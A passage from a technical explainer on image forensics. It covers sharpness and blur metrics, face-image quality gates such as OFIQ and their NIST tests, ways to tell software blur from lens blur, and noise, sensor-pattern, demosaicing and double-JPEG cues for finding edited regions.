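where w₀ is the width at which blur becomes just noticeable at the local contrast, and β is a constant fitted to viewers' answers. At w = w₀ the probability is 63 per cent. The model then combines the edges of a region into the chance that a viewer notices blur at one or more of them. It needs edges to work with, and it predicts what people see, which may differ from what a recognition model needs.

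Re-blurring relies on the fact that a second blur changes a sharp picture more than one that is already soft. A 2022 draft of the international face-quality standard suggested averaging each pixel of the face with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 square and adding up the changes. In a single row, the change at a pixel is

(I(i − 1) + I(i) + I(i + 1)) / 3 − I(i) = L(i) / 3

so this is the Laplacian again, and noise and contrast affect it in the same way.

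Zhuo and Sim avoided the dependence on contrast by dividing the gradient of the original image by that of the re-blurred one, as Golestaneh and Karam explain. For an isolated edge that a Gaussian of width σ has blurred, the steepest gradient is proportional to the edge's contrast divided by σ. A second Gaussian of width σ₀ increases the total width to √(σ² + σ₀²). The contrast cancels in the ratio R of the two gradients, which leaves

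σ = σ₀ / √(R² − 1)

The result is a blur width in pixels. It becomes unreliable when edges lie so close together that their blurred slopes overlap.

### Mapping blur within an image

A score for the whole image can miss a small blurred area. If a number plate contributes 2 per cent of the sum of L² in a photograph of a street, erasing all its detail lowers the sum by only 2 per cent. A portrait with a sharp face can also score low because its background is soft. A local blur map avoids both problems by estimating sharpness around every pixel.

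Golestaneh and Karam's method applies a very slight Gaussian blur to suppress noise, then computes the gradient strength at each pixel. It takes patches of four sizes around each pixel, from 7 to 63 pixels across, because the same area can look sharp at one scale and blurred at another. It sorts the high-frequency DCT strengths from all four patches by size and rescales the values at each rank to run from 0 to 1 across the image. The largest of the lower-ranked values becomes the pixel's sharpness. The method then gives more weight to areas with varied content and smooths the resulting sharpness map without crossing object boundaries.

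They tested it on 1,000 photographs in which people had marked the blurred regions. Of these, 704 had defocus blur and 296 had motion blur. At every level of recall, the method had higher precision than the ten others they compared it with. Faint added noise hardly changed the results, and noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range lowered them only slightly.

Because the ranks in such a map are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each image, the least blurred part of a completely blurred photograph can still receive a high value. The map is therefore suited to finding a blurred date on a sharp page, but a separate measure is needed to determine whether the whole page is sharp.

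Blur is harder to detect on smooth surfaces, because a clean white car door in focus has little more fine detail than one out of focus. In *A Novel Defocus-blur Region Detection Approach*, Basar, Ali and colleagues (2023) compared DCT strengths before and after adding Gaussian blur, and describe their method as only a partial solution to this problem. Its best F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.918 on one collection of photographs and 0.794 on another. Merkle and colleagues report that trained neural networks significantly outperform methods built on hand-chosen features.

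### Scenes and files that mislead the scores

The low-contrast step in the table has the same sum of L² as the blurred edge, although it is perfectly sharp. In real scenes, fog has this effect because it scatters light into the camera and reduces the difference between bright and dark areas. Dim light also reduces this difference, and halving it cuts L² to a quarter. The camera may then amplify the signal, which restores the contrast but makes noise more visible, and its noise reduction may remove some real detail along with the noise. A night photograph can therefore score higher or lower than a daytime photograph with the same focus.

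Resizing an image also changes the score. Enlarging the sharp row fourfold, with evenly spaced values filling the gaps between the original pixels, turns its step into the four-step rise, and shrinking a blurred picture makes its edges steeper. JPEG compression lowers the score by removing fine detail and raises it by adding seams at the edges of its blocks. In a row of 100 pixels, 12 seams, each only 10 brightness levels high, add 2,400 to the sum of L², nearly twice what the blurred edge adds.

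A single sharpness score doesn't show the direction of motion blur. If the camera moves sideways, vertical edges blur while horizontal ones stay sharp, so a photograph of window blinds may keep most of its score while one of a picket fence loses nearly all of it.

For these reasons, a threshold that works for one camera can fail for another. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 on one camera and 5 on another. With the example row, the variance of the Laplacian is about 224 for a sharp image and 37 for a blurred one on the first camera, and about 350 and 163 on the second. A threshold of 150 separates the sharp image from the blurred one on the first camera but accepts both on the second. Anyone setting a threshold needs sharp and blurred images from the camera that will be used, at the size and compression the system will receive.

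How sharp a photograph needs to be also depends on the task. Many face recognition networks shrink faces to 112 by 112 pixels, which discards fine detail (BSI, 2022). Human inspectors and software that looks for manipulated faces may need that detail, so a photograph can be sharp enough for matching but too blurred to check for tampering.

### Learned quality models

Developers can train a network to predict quality instead of choosing a formula. Some networks learn from people's ratings of how good an image looks, and others learn how useful an image is to a recognition system. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes a method of the second kind, SER-FIQ, that needs no quality labels. It runs a face recognition network several times on the same image, each time with a random part of the network switched off. The image receives a high score if the network's numerical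 description of the face hardly changes.

Nadali, Kabbani and Busch (2025) compared five algorithms for detecting motion blur in faces. DenseNet169 matched expert judgement most closely, but another network, CNN-R, best predicted how well face recognition would work.

*FaceOracle* (2025) explains that, in the face-quality standard, a unified quality score rates the whole image and a component rates one property, such as pose or exposure. Blur, a turned head and a hand over the mouth can all lower a unified score. This score may predict recognition errors better than a sharpness score does, but it contains even less information about what is wrong.

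### Quality gates for faces

A quality gate compares one or more of these scores with a threshold. Border and passport authorities have developed such gates further than most, because a poor photograph in their records can cause errors for years. Merkle and colleagues report that blur weakens face recognition and that sharpening the face images first does not help, so they expect rejecting blurred images to make a system more accurate.

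The international standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, specifies a unified score and separate measures, including sharpness, compression, lighting and pose, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality* (2025). Its reference implementation is OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), a free program whose development BSI funded. The developers released version 1.0 in November 2024 and plan to complete version 2.0 by the end of 2027. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) adapts OFIQ's measures of lighting, sharpness and other properties of the photograph to identity cards, but omits those of a person's pose or expression.

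OFIQ calculates sharpness only within the face. It combines features from a Sobel filter, a Laplace filter and the difference between the image and an averaged copy (Merkle, 2025, *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)*). A random forest, a set of decision trees whose votes are combined, turns these features into a score. The developers trained the forest on both real and artificial blur.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public tests of such programs. For the April 2024 version of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) blurred sharp police photographs with Gaussians up to 7 pixels wide. They calculated the rank correlation between the amount of blur and the resolution each program reported. A perfect result is −1, which means the reported resolution always falls as blur increases, and 0 means no consistent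 relation.

The best of 20 programs reached a correlation of −0.86 between blur and reported resolution, and the one whose sharpness measure OFIQ uses reached −0.82. Three were within 0.03 of zero, and two had clearly positive correlations, so they tended to report higher resolution for blurrier pictures. The programs ranked differently on motion blur. In that test they reported the amount of blur itself, so a perfect correlation was +1. The best program reached 0.91, but the one behind OFIQ's sharpness measure reached only 0.33. OFIQ 1 has no separate check for motion blur, though its developers plan to add one in version 2.0.

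The test design may explain part of the shortfall. The distance between the eyes ranged from about 15 to 600 pixels, so a blur of 7 pixels covers nearly half that distance in the smallest faces and about 1 per cent in the largest. The test treats both as equally blurred, but a program that measured how much facial detail remained would rate them very differently. A later preliminary study, *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025), divided the blur width by the distance between the eyes. As this ratio rose towards 0.04, recognition software gave lower similarity scores to pairs of photographs of the same person.

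All the blur in these tests was artificial. Merkle reports that OFIQ's sharpness measure ranked fifth of 34 at NIST, but describes its accuracy on naturally blurred photographs as high, though not very high, and the task as challenging. The NIST figures therefore probably overstate how well the measure works on natural blur.

Smooth young faces might also score lower than wrinkled ones in equally sharp photographs, because they have less fine skin texture. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and security databases, replies in *OFIQ*'s answers to users' questions about the program that the measure does not rely on the Laplace filter alone. This response is incomplete, since the other two features also react to wrinkles, and the difference from an averaged copy is closely related to the Laplacian. The random forest may have learned to allow for smooth skin, but only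 a comparison across age groups can settle the question.

### How well a gate predicts failure

A gate can reject a good image, which wastes time and money, or accept a poor one, which leads to recognition errors later. NIST measures this balance by discarding the images with the lowest quality scores and checking how often recognition still fails on the rest. Yang illustrates the method with eight pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person. Recognition fails on three pairs, with quality scores of 74, 32 and 27. Discarding the three lowest scores removes two failures and one successful match with a score of 29. The failure rate falls from three in eight to one in five, and the remaining failure, at 74, has one of the highest scores.

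Quality-scoring programs only partly predict which face images will fail recognition. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* sets recognition thresholds so that 1 per cent of genuine pairs fail to match. Discarding the 1 per cent of images with the worst quality scores would remove every failure if the scores predicted failure perfectly, but some failures remain. The programs are better at finding the few least recognisable images than at finding a larger group of moderately poor ones.

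Merkle reports that OFIQ's unified score ranked first among 52 programs in NIST's test when 5 per cent of images were discarded. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that a study released by the US Department of Homeland Security found the program of little help for the department's own uses of face recognition. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reports that Christoph Busch, who works on OFIQ, disputes how far this finding applies elsewhere, citing the size of the dataset and the choice of recognition systems. Both results can be right, because a quality score adds little when the recognition software already handles most of the images it receives.

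The standard sets no thresholds. eu-LISA says the right threshold depends on the system and the use, and refers to a separate technical report that will recommend values. A passport photograph that must last ten years justifies a stricter limit than a picture taken at a border gate, where the traveller can try again.

### What a rejection establishes

With a suitable threshold, a low sharpness score suggests that an image is probably too poor for a particular task. The score doesn't show the cause, because missed focus, a greasy lens, fog and a blur filter can all produce the same number. A sharp photograph of a blank wall can produce it too.

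Commercial services may provide even less information. Huawei Cloud's *Image Clarity Detect (Deprecated)* describes a blur check for photographs of business forms, which has since been withdrawn. It returned the label "clarity" or "blur" with a confidence value, and used a default threshold of 0.8. In the documented example, the image is labelled blurred with a confidence of 0.71, which is confidence that the form is blurred, not a 71 per cent chance of fraud.

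Separate scores for sharpness, exposure, compression and pose can narrow down the cause of a low sharpness score. If sharpness and contrast are both low, fog or poor light is a reasonable guess, and a photographer can act on it. If only sharpness is low, the cause could be accidental or deliberate, and only other evidence can show which.

A high sharpness score does not rule out concealment either. A photograph with one blurred number plate can pass a check that scores the whole image, and so can a sharp face that belongs to someone else.

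## Can software blur be told from lens blur?

Software blur can often be told from lens blur by the noise in the image, because software blur smooths the noise and lens blur leaves it in place. A low sharpness score can't be used to distinguish the two.

### How much noise software removes

Suppose a photograph of a grey wall contains noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels, independent from pixel to pixel. Someone smooths it with a Gaussian of width σ, whose squared weights add up to about 1/(4πσ²). The smoothing therefore divides the standard deviation by

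2σ√π

For a width of 2 pixels this is 2 · 2 · 1.77, or about 7.1, so the noise drops from 5 to 0.7. If the photographer had put the wall out of focus instead, the noise would have stayed near 5.

The drop is smaller in practice, because demosaicing, noise reduction and compression have already made neighbouring errors alike. Suppose the existing noise is as smooth as independent noise that has passed through a Gaussian of width τ. Smoothing it again with a Gaussian of width σ leaves the share

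τ / √(τ² + σ²)

With τ = 1 and σ = 2, 45 per cent of the noise remains, so it falls from 5 to 2.2 rather than to 0.7. The camera's noise reduction may also remove more noise from a smooth, defocused background than from a detailed subject, which would bring the noise level in lens blur closer to that in software blur.

Noise also varies with brightness, so an examiner can plot the noise of many small patches against their brightness. If someone has blurred a grey number plate in software, its patches should show less noise than equally bright patches of road. The patches must be nearly uniform, because the usual noise estimates count texture such as gravel or grass as noise. Blur over the whole frame is harder to find, since it lowers the noise everywhere and leaves no untouched area for comparison. The examiner then needs to know how noisy that camera's pictures normally are.

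### Five cues plotted against brightness

In 2018, McCloskey and colleagues built a detector on this comparison and tested it on portrait-mode photos. The test was demanding because the phones measured scene depth and blurred each object by a plausible amount.

The detector computes five cues across the image. Three estimate noise: the local variation in colour, the strength of the brightness gradient, and an older measure by Mahdian and Saic. The fourth measures traces of demosaicing. The detector re-estimates the colours from neighbouring pixels, once for each of the four possible positions of the Bayer mosaic, and measures each result's error against the picture. In an untouched photograph one position should fit better than the others, and smoothing makes the four errors more alike. The fifth cue is the probability that a block was JPEG-compressed twice. The iPhone apparently compressed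 a photograph, blurred the background and compressed the result again, so the sharp areas showed double compression more clearly than the blurred ones.

The detector then divides the image into small patches of similar pixels. For each of the five cues, it sorts the patches by brightness and cue value into a 101 by 101 histogram, which shows how the cue varies with brightness. A separate network classifies each histogram as genuine or manipulated, and the detector uses the majority result.

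McCloskey and colleagues trained the networks on 1,320 photographs and tested them on another 840. Half of the test images were portrait-mode pictures from an iPhone 7 Plus and a Huawei Mate 9, and the other half were genuine pictures from the same phones and from a Canon camera with a much larger lens. The vote was correct for 98 per cent of the test images. Four standard networks that received only the pixels reached 76 to 78 per cent.

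Much of the improvement came from relating the cues to brightness. The same four networks scored only 69 to 79 per cent on maps of the cues alone. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, scored 83 to 91 per cent on the individual histograms. In one example, noise was more even across the portrait-mode picture than across the genuine one, so a test for uneven noise would have flagged the genuine picture.

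The 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence about lens blur than it first appears. Only 140 of the 420 genuine test images came from the Canon, and the other 280 came from phones, which keep most of a scene in focus. The detector was therefore mainly distinguishing portrait-mode pictures from sharp ones. McCloskey and colleagues give no separate error rate for the Canon images.

The detector was also tested on images from a 2017 NIST forensics challenge, which covered many kinds of edits, cameras and compression settings.

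| Accuracy (per cent) | Portrait-mode test | NIST images, trained on portrait-mode set | NIST images, trained on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour variation | 85.0 | 61.0 | 74.6 |
| Brightness gradient | 95.4 | 61.7 | 67.3 |
| Mahdian and Saic's noise measure | 96.7 | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| Demosaicing | 91.9 | 58.7 | 68.5 |
| Double compression | 94.6 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Vote of all five | 98.2 | 62.3 | 77.1 |

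Guessing would score 50 per cent on the NIST images. The score fell partly because some of the edits did not create inconsistent blur, so a detector of missing noise had little to find. Resizing and compression also smooth the noise in genuine pictures. Double compression became almost useless as a cue, probably because it depends on the order in which a particular phone blurs and compresses its pictures.

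Training on NIST images alone raised the vote's accuracy only to 63 per cent, so unfamiliar images were not the only problem. McCloskey and colleagues point out that this training set was smaller. Combining the two sets helped considerably, but the detector still misjudged nearly one image in four, and the vote was hardly better than the best single cue.

### The shape of a blurred edge

The camera's tone curve provides evidence that doesn't depend on noise, because optical blur occurs before the camera applies the curve and software blur usually occurs after.

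If a lens blurs an edge between black and white over four equal steps, the light rises through 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Approximating the camera's tone curve with a square root gives brightness values of 0, 50, 71, 87 and 100 in the file. If the camera records a sharp edge instead, the file contains a single jump from 0 to 100, and an editing program that spreads this jump over four equal steps produces 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The lens-blurred edge therefore rises steeply on its dark side and levels off on its bright side, while the software-blurred edge is symmetric.

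The same difference appears for any smooth tone curve f. Let r(x) be the amount of light at position x after the lens has blurred it. The slope of the lens-blurred edge is

f′(r(x)) · r′(x)

For an edge at position c, with light levels a and b on its two sides, software blur with kernel K gives the slope

(f(b) − f(a)) · K(x − c)

The second expression is symmetric around c whenever the kernel is. The first contains the factor f′, the slope of the tone curve, which is typically large in dark areas and small in bright ones. White letters on a dark background therefore look bolder when a lens has blurred them.

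McCloskey (2022) tested this cue on photographs of printed logos, all taken with one Canon camera. The collection contained 1,533 pictures with genuine blur and 1,277 with software blur of matching strength. For each edge, the method plots pixel brightness against the local slope, then classifies the resulting shape with LeNet, a small network designed to read handwritten characters. It classified 99 per cent of the edge patches correctly, compared with 90 per cent for a network given only the pixels.

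The method also has to account for how steep the edge is, because a sharp edge is nearly symmetric too and otherwise resembles a software-blurred one. It works only when the blur is fairly wide. The tests used high-contrast logos on flat paper, which are easier than most real scenes. They also used a single camera, but this is less of a concern because McCloskey reports that nearly 200 modern cameras had very similar tone curves.

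Newer software can reproduce the lens-like profile. *Synthetic Depth-of-Field with a Single-Camera Mobile Phone* (2018), Google's account of its portrait mode, describes blurring the image before applying the tone correction. The blurred edges should therefore be asymmetric, like those from a lens. Lee and colleagues' 2026 simulation of lens blur uses the same order and also models the camera's later processing. An asymmetric edge therefore doesn't prove that a lens caused the blur, though a symmetric one is still useful evidence of an ordinary blur filter.

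### Blur that does not fit the scene

Other checks compare blurred areas with one another or with the layout of the scene. *Edge-based Blur Metric for Tamper Detection* (Cao, Zhao and Ni, 2010) looks for signs of retouching by hand. Forgers often blur the outline of a pasted object to hide the join, but they rarely blur it evenly, whereas natural blur changes gradually along an edge.

Cao and colleagues' method estimates the width of the blur at each pixel along a suspicious edge, fits a straight line to these widths, and uses the variance around the line as its score. In a photograph of a door, two natural edges scored 27 and 82. A pasted edge scored 1 before it was blurred, and 155 and 915 in two retouched versions. The method therefore detects the retouching rather than the pasting, and the gap between 82 and 155 leaves little room for error. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that careful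 retouching can evade detection. Software that blurs a whole number plate evenly would probably evade it too.

The type of blur can also be inconsistent within an image. If the camera shook during the exposure, objects at similar distances should be smeared along much the same path, so a number plate with round, defocus-like blur would be suspicious. McCloskey and colleagues describe work by Bahrami and colleagues, who divided images into regions and labelled the blur in each, but left the final judgement to a person. That judgement is necessary because a car driving through a still scene is blurred differently from its surroundings even in an unaltered photo.

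Blur should also match the object's distance from the camera. *Detecting Digital Tampering by Blur Estimation* (Hsiao and Pei, 2005) applied this principle to photographs in which someone had replaced a face. The program compared the frequency content of each 8 by 8 block with the average for the image, and marked blocks with unusually little fine detail as blurred. In a photograph focused on a boy, it marked his cheeks and chin, although his whole face should have been in focus. Hsiao and Pei concluded that someone had smoothed the join.

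The user still has to adjust the program's threshold and decide which marked areas are suspicious and which are merely smooth skin.

Portrait mode passes a rough version of this check, but it doesn't imitate a lens exactly. Google's 2018 version calculates the radius of the blur as

r = κ · max(0, |d − d_focus| − d₀)

Here d is the disparity, a measure of depth that the phone obtains from slightly different views through the lens. d_focus is the disparity at the chosen subject, and κ sets the strength of the blur. With a lens, blur grows as soon as an object leaves the plane of focus. In Google's version, everything whose disparity is within d₀ of the subject's stays sharp, so a dog's nose is as clear as its eyes. The blur radius also cannot exceed 30 pixels.

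An examiner could use these departures from optics to recognise portrait mode. Other departures are mistakes. When its camera can't measure depth, a phone may blur a cushion at almost the same distance as the child resting on it. A depth check that looked for such mistakes would mostly flag family photographs.

### Defocus maps and synthetic images

Jeon and Woo (2025), in *Seeing Through the Blur*, use defocus blur to detect fake faces. They argue that image generators don't model lenses, so the pictures they produce are often sharp everywhere or blurred in implausible places. They estimate the blur at every pixel with Zhuo and Sim's re-blurring method, and the resulting defocus map is the only input to their detection network.

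Jeon and Woo tested the network on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of videos in which researchers had swapped faces or changed expressions by four methods. On the uncompressed version, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.998, so the network had a 99.8 per cent chance of scoring a random fake above a random genuine image. The best competing method had an AUC of 0.994. Jeon and Woo took the competing figures from a published benchmark instead of rerunning the methods, so this small difference may not show that their network is better.

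It is also unclear whether the network relies on the optics of defocus. Jeon and Woo expected blur to change more abruptly in fake images, and compared its local variance in 6,400 genuine and 6,400 fake ones. The difference was statistically significant but tiny: the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 4.9 percentage points, so even the best threshold on this measure would classify about 52.5 per cent of the images correctly. The network must be using something more informative in the maps. It may be detecting the resizing and blending involved in swapping a face, which alter edges regardless of their distance from the camera. Jeon and Woo show that the network concentrates on the altered parts of the face, but this is consistent with its using either defocus or the effects of resizing and blending.

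A second experiment used whole scenes. The synthetic images came from a computer-animated film and a collection of rendered street scenes, with defocus added in software. An Xception network given only the images classified 95.1 per cent of them correctly, and adding the defocus maps raised this to 97.2 per cent. With a ResNet-50 network, the gain was only 0.3 percentage points. Because the synthetic images were conventional computer graphics, the experiment doesn't show how well defocus maps would help detect images from current generators.

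Compression weakens the method. Jeon and Woo report that their accuracy on C40, the heavily compressed version of FaceForensics++, was competitive but below that of the best methods. They give no figure. They attribute the shortfall to compression artefacts, which disturb the edges the method uses to estimate blur.

A plausible defocus map is limited evidence that an image is authentic, because portrait mode and simulations such as Lee and colleagues' also produce blur that varies with depth. Conversely, a genuine phone photograph of a landscape may be sharp from the foreground to the horizon.

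### Software blur in innocent photographs

A platform that treated software blur as a sign of deception would wrongly flag many harmless pictures, even if its detector were perfect. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues searched FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs, for the artificial noise that iPhones add in portrait mode, which blurs the background in software. They found it in about 18 per cent of the 12-megapixel images.

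One solution is to identify portrait mode images and treat them separately. This is possible for Apple's portrait mode because its noise comes from a fixed pattern. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues subtract a local average from the image, measure the correlation between the remaining noise and the known pattern, and flag the image if the correlation exceeds 0.01. Such a low threshold can work because the comparison covers 12 million pixels. If those pixels were independent, chance correlations would typically be about 0.0003.

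The method recognised 401 of 402 iPhone portraits and raised no false alarms among 9,677 other images. In the one portrait it missed, the pattern covered only a small area. In the test on FFHQ, the method raised one false alarm, on a picture from a conventional camera. The pattern varies with the resolution, phone model and operating system, so the examiner needs an up-to-date library of patterns.

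The same correlation can show where in a picture the pattern occurs. If the pattern covers the whole blurred background except for one equally blurred number plate, someone has probably blurred the plate separately. Small gaps are weaker evidence, because recent iPhones appear to omit the pattern around some edges.

Samsung phones need a different test. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, found that several models add a diagonal pattern to ordinary photographs. These include international versions of the Galaxy S9 and S10, and the mid-range A56 from 2025. In their example portrait, the pattern is missing from the blurred background but present throughout the original photograph. A gap in the pattern can therefore reveal software blur on these phones, but it can't show whether the phone or an editing program produced the blur.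 The S20 to S24 models mostly lack the pattern, so the test doesn't cover them.

For iPhone pictures, it is simpler for an insurer to ask the owner for the unblurred photograph, which the phone keeps and the owner can recover by switching off the portrait effect. McCloskey suggests that a social platform screening millions of images might ignore portrait-mode blur, whereas an insurance claim or court case may justify closer examination.

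Phone features other than portrait mode can also mislead a detector. McCloskey describes a Google method that combines several frames and no longer needs demosaicing, so a missing mosaic pattern in a recent phone picture may be unrelated to blur.

### Restored noise and re-encoding

Someone who knows about the noise test can add grain after blurring an image, as phones do in portrait mode. Google's 2018 system combines several small tiles of noise, with sizes chosen so that the pattern doesn't visibly repeat. It scales the result to the sensor's expected noise at each point and adds it only to the blurred areas, which restores the relationship between noise and brightness that the 2018 detector examines.

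Added noise doesn't always defeat that detector. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found Apple's artificial noise in portraits from an iPhone 7 Plus, one of the two phones on which McCloskey and colleagues tested the detector. The 2018 test pictures probably contained this noise too. If so, it was not realistic enough to hide the blur, though the detector could also use demosaicing and compression cues.

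This is only mildly reassuring, because Apple had no reason to imitate a sensor exactly. McCloskey considers detection reliable for the first portrait modes but doubts that it will remain so as phones improve. Neither the 2018 study nor Jeon and Woo's included an adaptive attacker who restored the noise specifically to pass the test, so their accuracy figures don't apply to that case.

An examiner who has the camera, or other pictures from it, can check for the sensor's fixed fingerprint, which software blur weakens and optical blur leaves intact. Adding random grain doesn't restore the fingerprint, so an area with normal noise but no fingerprint is suspicious, unless the phone blurred it in portrait mode.

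Re-encoding requires less skill than restoring noise. Shrinking and compressing a picture smooths the whole frame, which makes sharp and software-blurred areas more alike. Almost every social platform also does this to unaltered pictures, so a lack of noise in an uploaded image isn't suspicious in itself. McCloskey and colleagues left the separate effects of resizing and compression for later work. Their results on the varied NIST images suggest that the loss of detection accuracy can be large, although those images differed in other ways too.

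A known pattern survives re-encoding much better than a general difference in noise, because correlating an image with it combines faint evidence from the whole image. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues sent 48 iPhone portraits and 46 other pictures through WhatsApp, which by default reduced them from 12 to 2 megapixels, and their method still classified every one correctly. Its performance began to drop when they scaled portraits by a factor of 0.25 and compressed them, or scaled them by 0.1 without further compression. An examiner can therefore recognise many innocent portraits even after they have been shared. The method doesn't help against someone who blurs a picture and adds freshly generated grain, because the examiner has no known pattern to look for.

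## How do noise and compression traces reveal edited regions?

Besides blurring something in a photograph, someone can hide it by pasting an object over it, copying nearby grass across it, or using inpainting, in which a program fills the gap with invented background. The cues that separate software blur from lens blur can also help find these edits, because pasted or invented pixels rarely went through the same steps as the pixels around them. A detector computes a statistic for each small area and maps the areas that don't match the rest.

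### Local noise levels

To measure noise, a program has to cancel out the scene. Take a square of four pixels, with brightness a and b in the top row and c and e in the bottom row, and compute

d = (a − b − c + e) / 2

If the brightness is constant or rises steadily in any direction, d is zero. Independent noise with a standard deviation of σ gives d the same standard deviation. The program collects d over a block of the image and estimates

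σ = median(|d|) / 0.6745

because half of all values on a bell curve lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero. A few large values from edges barely move the median. Mahdian and Saic's detector, one of ten that VidalMata, Saboia and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection*, compared, uses diagonal differences like these and joins blocks with similar noise into regions.

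Barglazan and Brad (2024), in *Wavelet based inpainting detection*, measured the noise in a photograph from which a program had erased an object. In six frequency bands, the filled-in area had 26 to 52 per cent less noise than the rest of the picture. They propose treating a difference of more than 30 to 50 per cent as suspicious.

A gap of that size can also occur in an unedited photograph, because noise depends on brightness. With the simulation settings in *Statistical Analysis of Signal-Dependent Noise* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2020), and leaving out the tone curve, the standard deviation of the noise is 57 per cent higher in a bright area (nine tenths of full brightness) than in a dark one (a tenth). A white door in a dark wall could therefore look pasted in. Barglazan and Brad reduce this problem by comparing patches only within areas of similar colour and texture.

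Zou and colleagues compare each patch with the noise expected at its own brightness. For a patch of n pixels with average brightness m, measured variance s² and expected variance σ²(m), they compute

(n − 1) · s² / σ²(m)

If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, this number follows the chi-square distribution, which gives the probability of any result. For example, if a patch of 64 pixels has half the expected variance, the number is 31.5, and a value that low occurs by chance about 3 times in 10,000. But a 12-megapixel photograph contains 187,500 such patches, so roughly 60 of them would score this low without any editing. Zou and colleagues therefore also consider a patch's neighbours, which favours connected regions over scattered patches.

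Even a connected region with unusual noise may not have been tampered with. Fine texture can be mistaken for noise, and phones produce uneven noise when they merge frames or blur a background. Conversely, a pasted object may happen to have about as much noise as its surroundings, and filtering the finished picture can remove the difference.

### The sensor's fixed pattern

The fixed pattern of a camera's sensor is harder to match by accident. To extract it, an examiner gathers many photographs from the camera and subtracts a denoised copy from each, leaving its noise residual. Averaging the residuals cancels most of the random noise and leaves the pattern.

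The examiner then multiplies the pattern by the brightness of the questioned image, since the pattern grows with the light, and correlates the result z with the image's residual w:

ρ = Σ(w − w̄)(z − z̄) / √(Σ(w − w̄)² · Σ(z − z̄)²)

The bars denote averages over the tested area. ρ is positive if the pixels came from this sensor in this position, and it should be close to zero in a pasted or generated area.

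The test needs a fairly large area. Suppose the pattern contributes 0.5 brightness levels to the residual and everything else contributes 5, so the expected correlation ρ is about 0.1. If the pixels are independent, chance correlations have a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of pixels. For an area of 64 by 64 pixels this is 0.016, so a missing pattern stands out. For 16 by 16 pixels it is 0.063, and the examiner can't reliably tell a missing pattern from a correlation that is low by chance.

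*Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method found altered regions in surveillance video with 94 to 100 per cent accuracy. It gives the regions' size as 100 to 150 square pixels, which presumably means squares 100 to 150 pixels wide.

The examiner also has to align the image with the pattern, so cropping or resizing complicates the test. Dark areas contain little of the pattern, fully white areas contain none, and strong texture leaks into the residual and masks the pattern. *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari, 2024) cites a study that found sensor patterns unsuitable for identifying the source camera of pictures shared on social media. According to Klier and Baier (2026), AI-enhanced photography is also making the method less reliable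 on new phones.

### The colour mosaic

Demosaicing traces can reveal edits without any reference photographs. A camera with a Bayer mosaic records green at half of the pixels and estimates it at the other half. If it estimates each missing value by averaging the four recorded neighbours, a detector that repeats this calculation will predict the estimated pixels perfectly, apart from rounding, but not the recorded ones. On a plain wall with a noise level of 4, the detector's typical error is about 3.2 at recorded pixels and zero at estimated ones. The detector computes the ratio of the two error variances in each small area. Resizing a pasted object mixes the two kinds of pixel, so the ratio in that area is close to one.

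Real cameras use more complicated formulas, so the contrast is weaker than in this example. The method also assumes that the edit disturbed the mosaic, but an object copied from the same photograph and moved by an even number of pixels in each direction still fits it. Resizing the whole picture or compressing it heavily removes the trace everywhere, and a detector may then mark areas more or less at random.

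### Two rounds of JPEG compression

JPEG rounds the strength of each wave pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, a process called quantisation. A second compression with a different step starts from values that are already rounded, so some results can no longer occur. Suppose a camera uses a step of 5 for one pattern, and an editing program then saves the picture with a step of 3.

| Original strength | After the first compression | Divided by 3 | After the second compression |
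|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | 5 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 7.5 to 12.5 | 10 | 3.33 | 9 |
| 12.5 to 17.5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 17.5 to 22.5 | 20 | 6.67 | 21 |
| 22.5 to 27.5 | 25 | 8.33 | 24 |

The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 are also multiples of 3, but no value in the original picture produces them. Real files still contain a few of them because the software rounds the pixel values between the two compressions.

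Suppose someone pasted in an object before the second save. Even if the object came from another JPEG, its old blocks have only a one in 64 chance of lining up with the new grid. Unless they line up, the object's values don't cluster on multiples of an earlier step, and the second compression produces the usual mixture, including 3, 12, 18 and 27. A block with several of these values probably doesn't belong to the original photograph.

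Values that occur in both areas provide weaker evidence. In the original area, a 6 can come from any strength between 2.5 and 7.5, a range of 5. In the pasted area, it can come only from strengths between 4.5 and 7.5, a range of 3. If all these strengths are about equally common, a 6 is 5/3 times as likely in the original area. A detector can multiply such ratios for all the patterns in a block to estimate the probability that the block went through both compressions.

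This works only if the original was a JPEG and the editor saved it on the same grid with a different quantization step, since two equal steps leave no gaps. Cropping or resizing the picture before the final save usually misaligns the grids in the unedited area too. Social platforms recompress almost every photograph, so double compression alone is not evidence of tampering, and a detector has to find a difference between areas.

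A popular shortcut, error level analysis, saves the image again and shows how much each part changes. Saving a picture twice at quality 90 is not, in general, equivalent to saving it once at quality 81, though *Scientific Image Tampering Detection Based On Noise Inconsistencies* (Xiang and Acuna, 2020) repeats this common explanation of the method. As in the example above, a second save can change nothing, because rounding multiples of 5 to multiples of 5 leaves them the same.

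### Blurring the join

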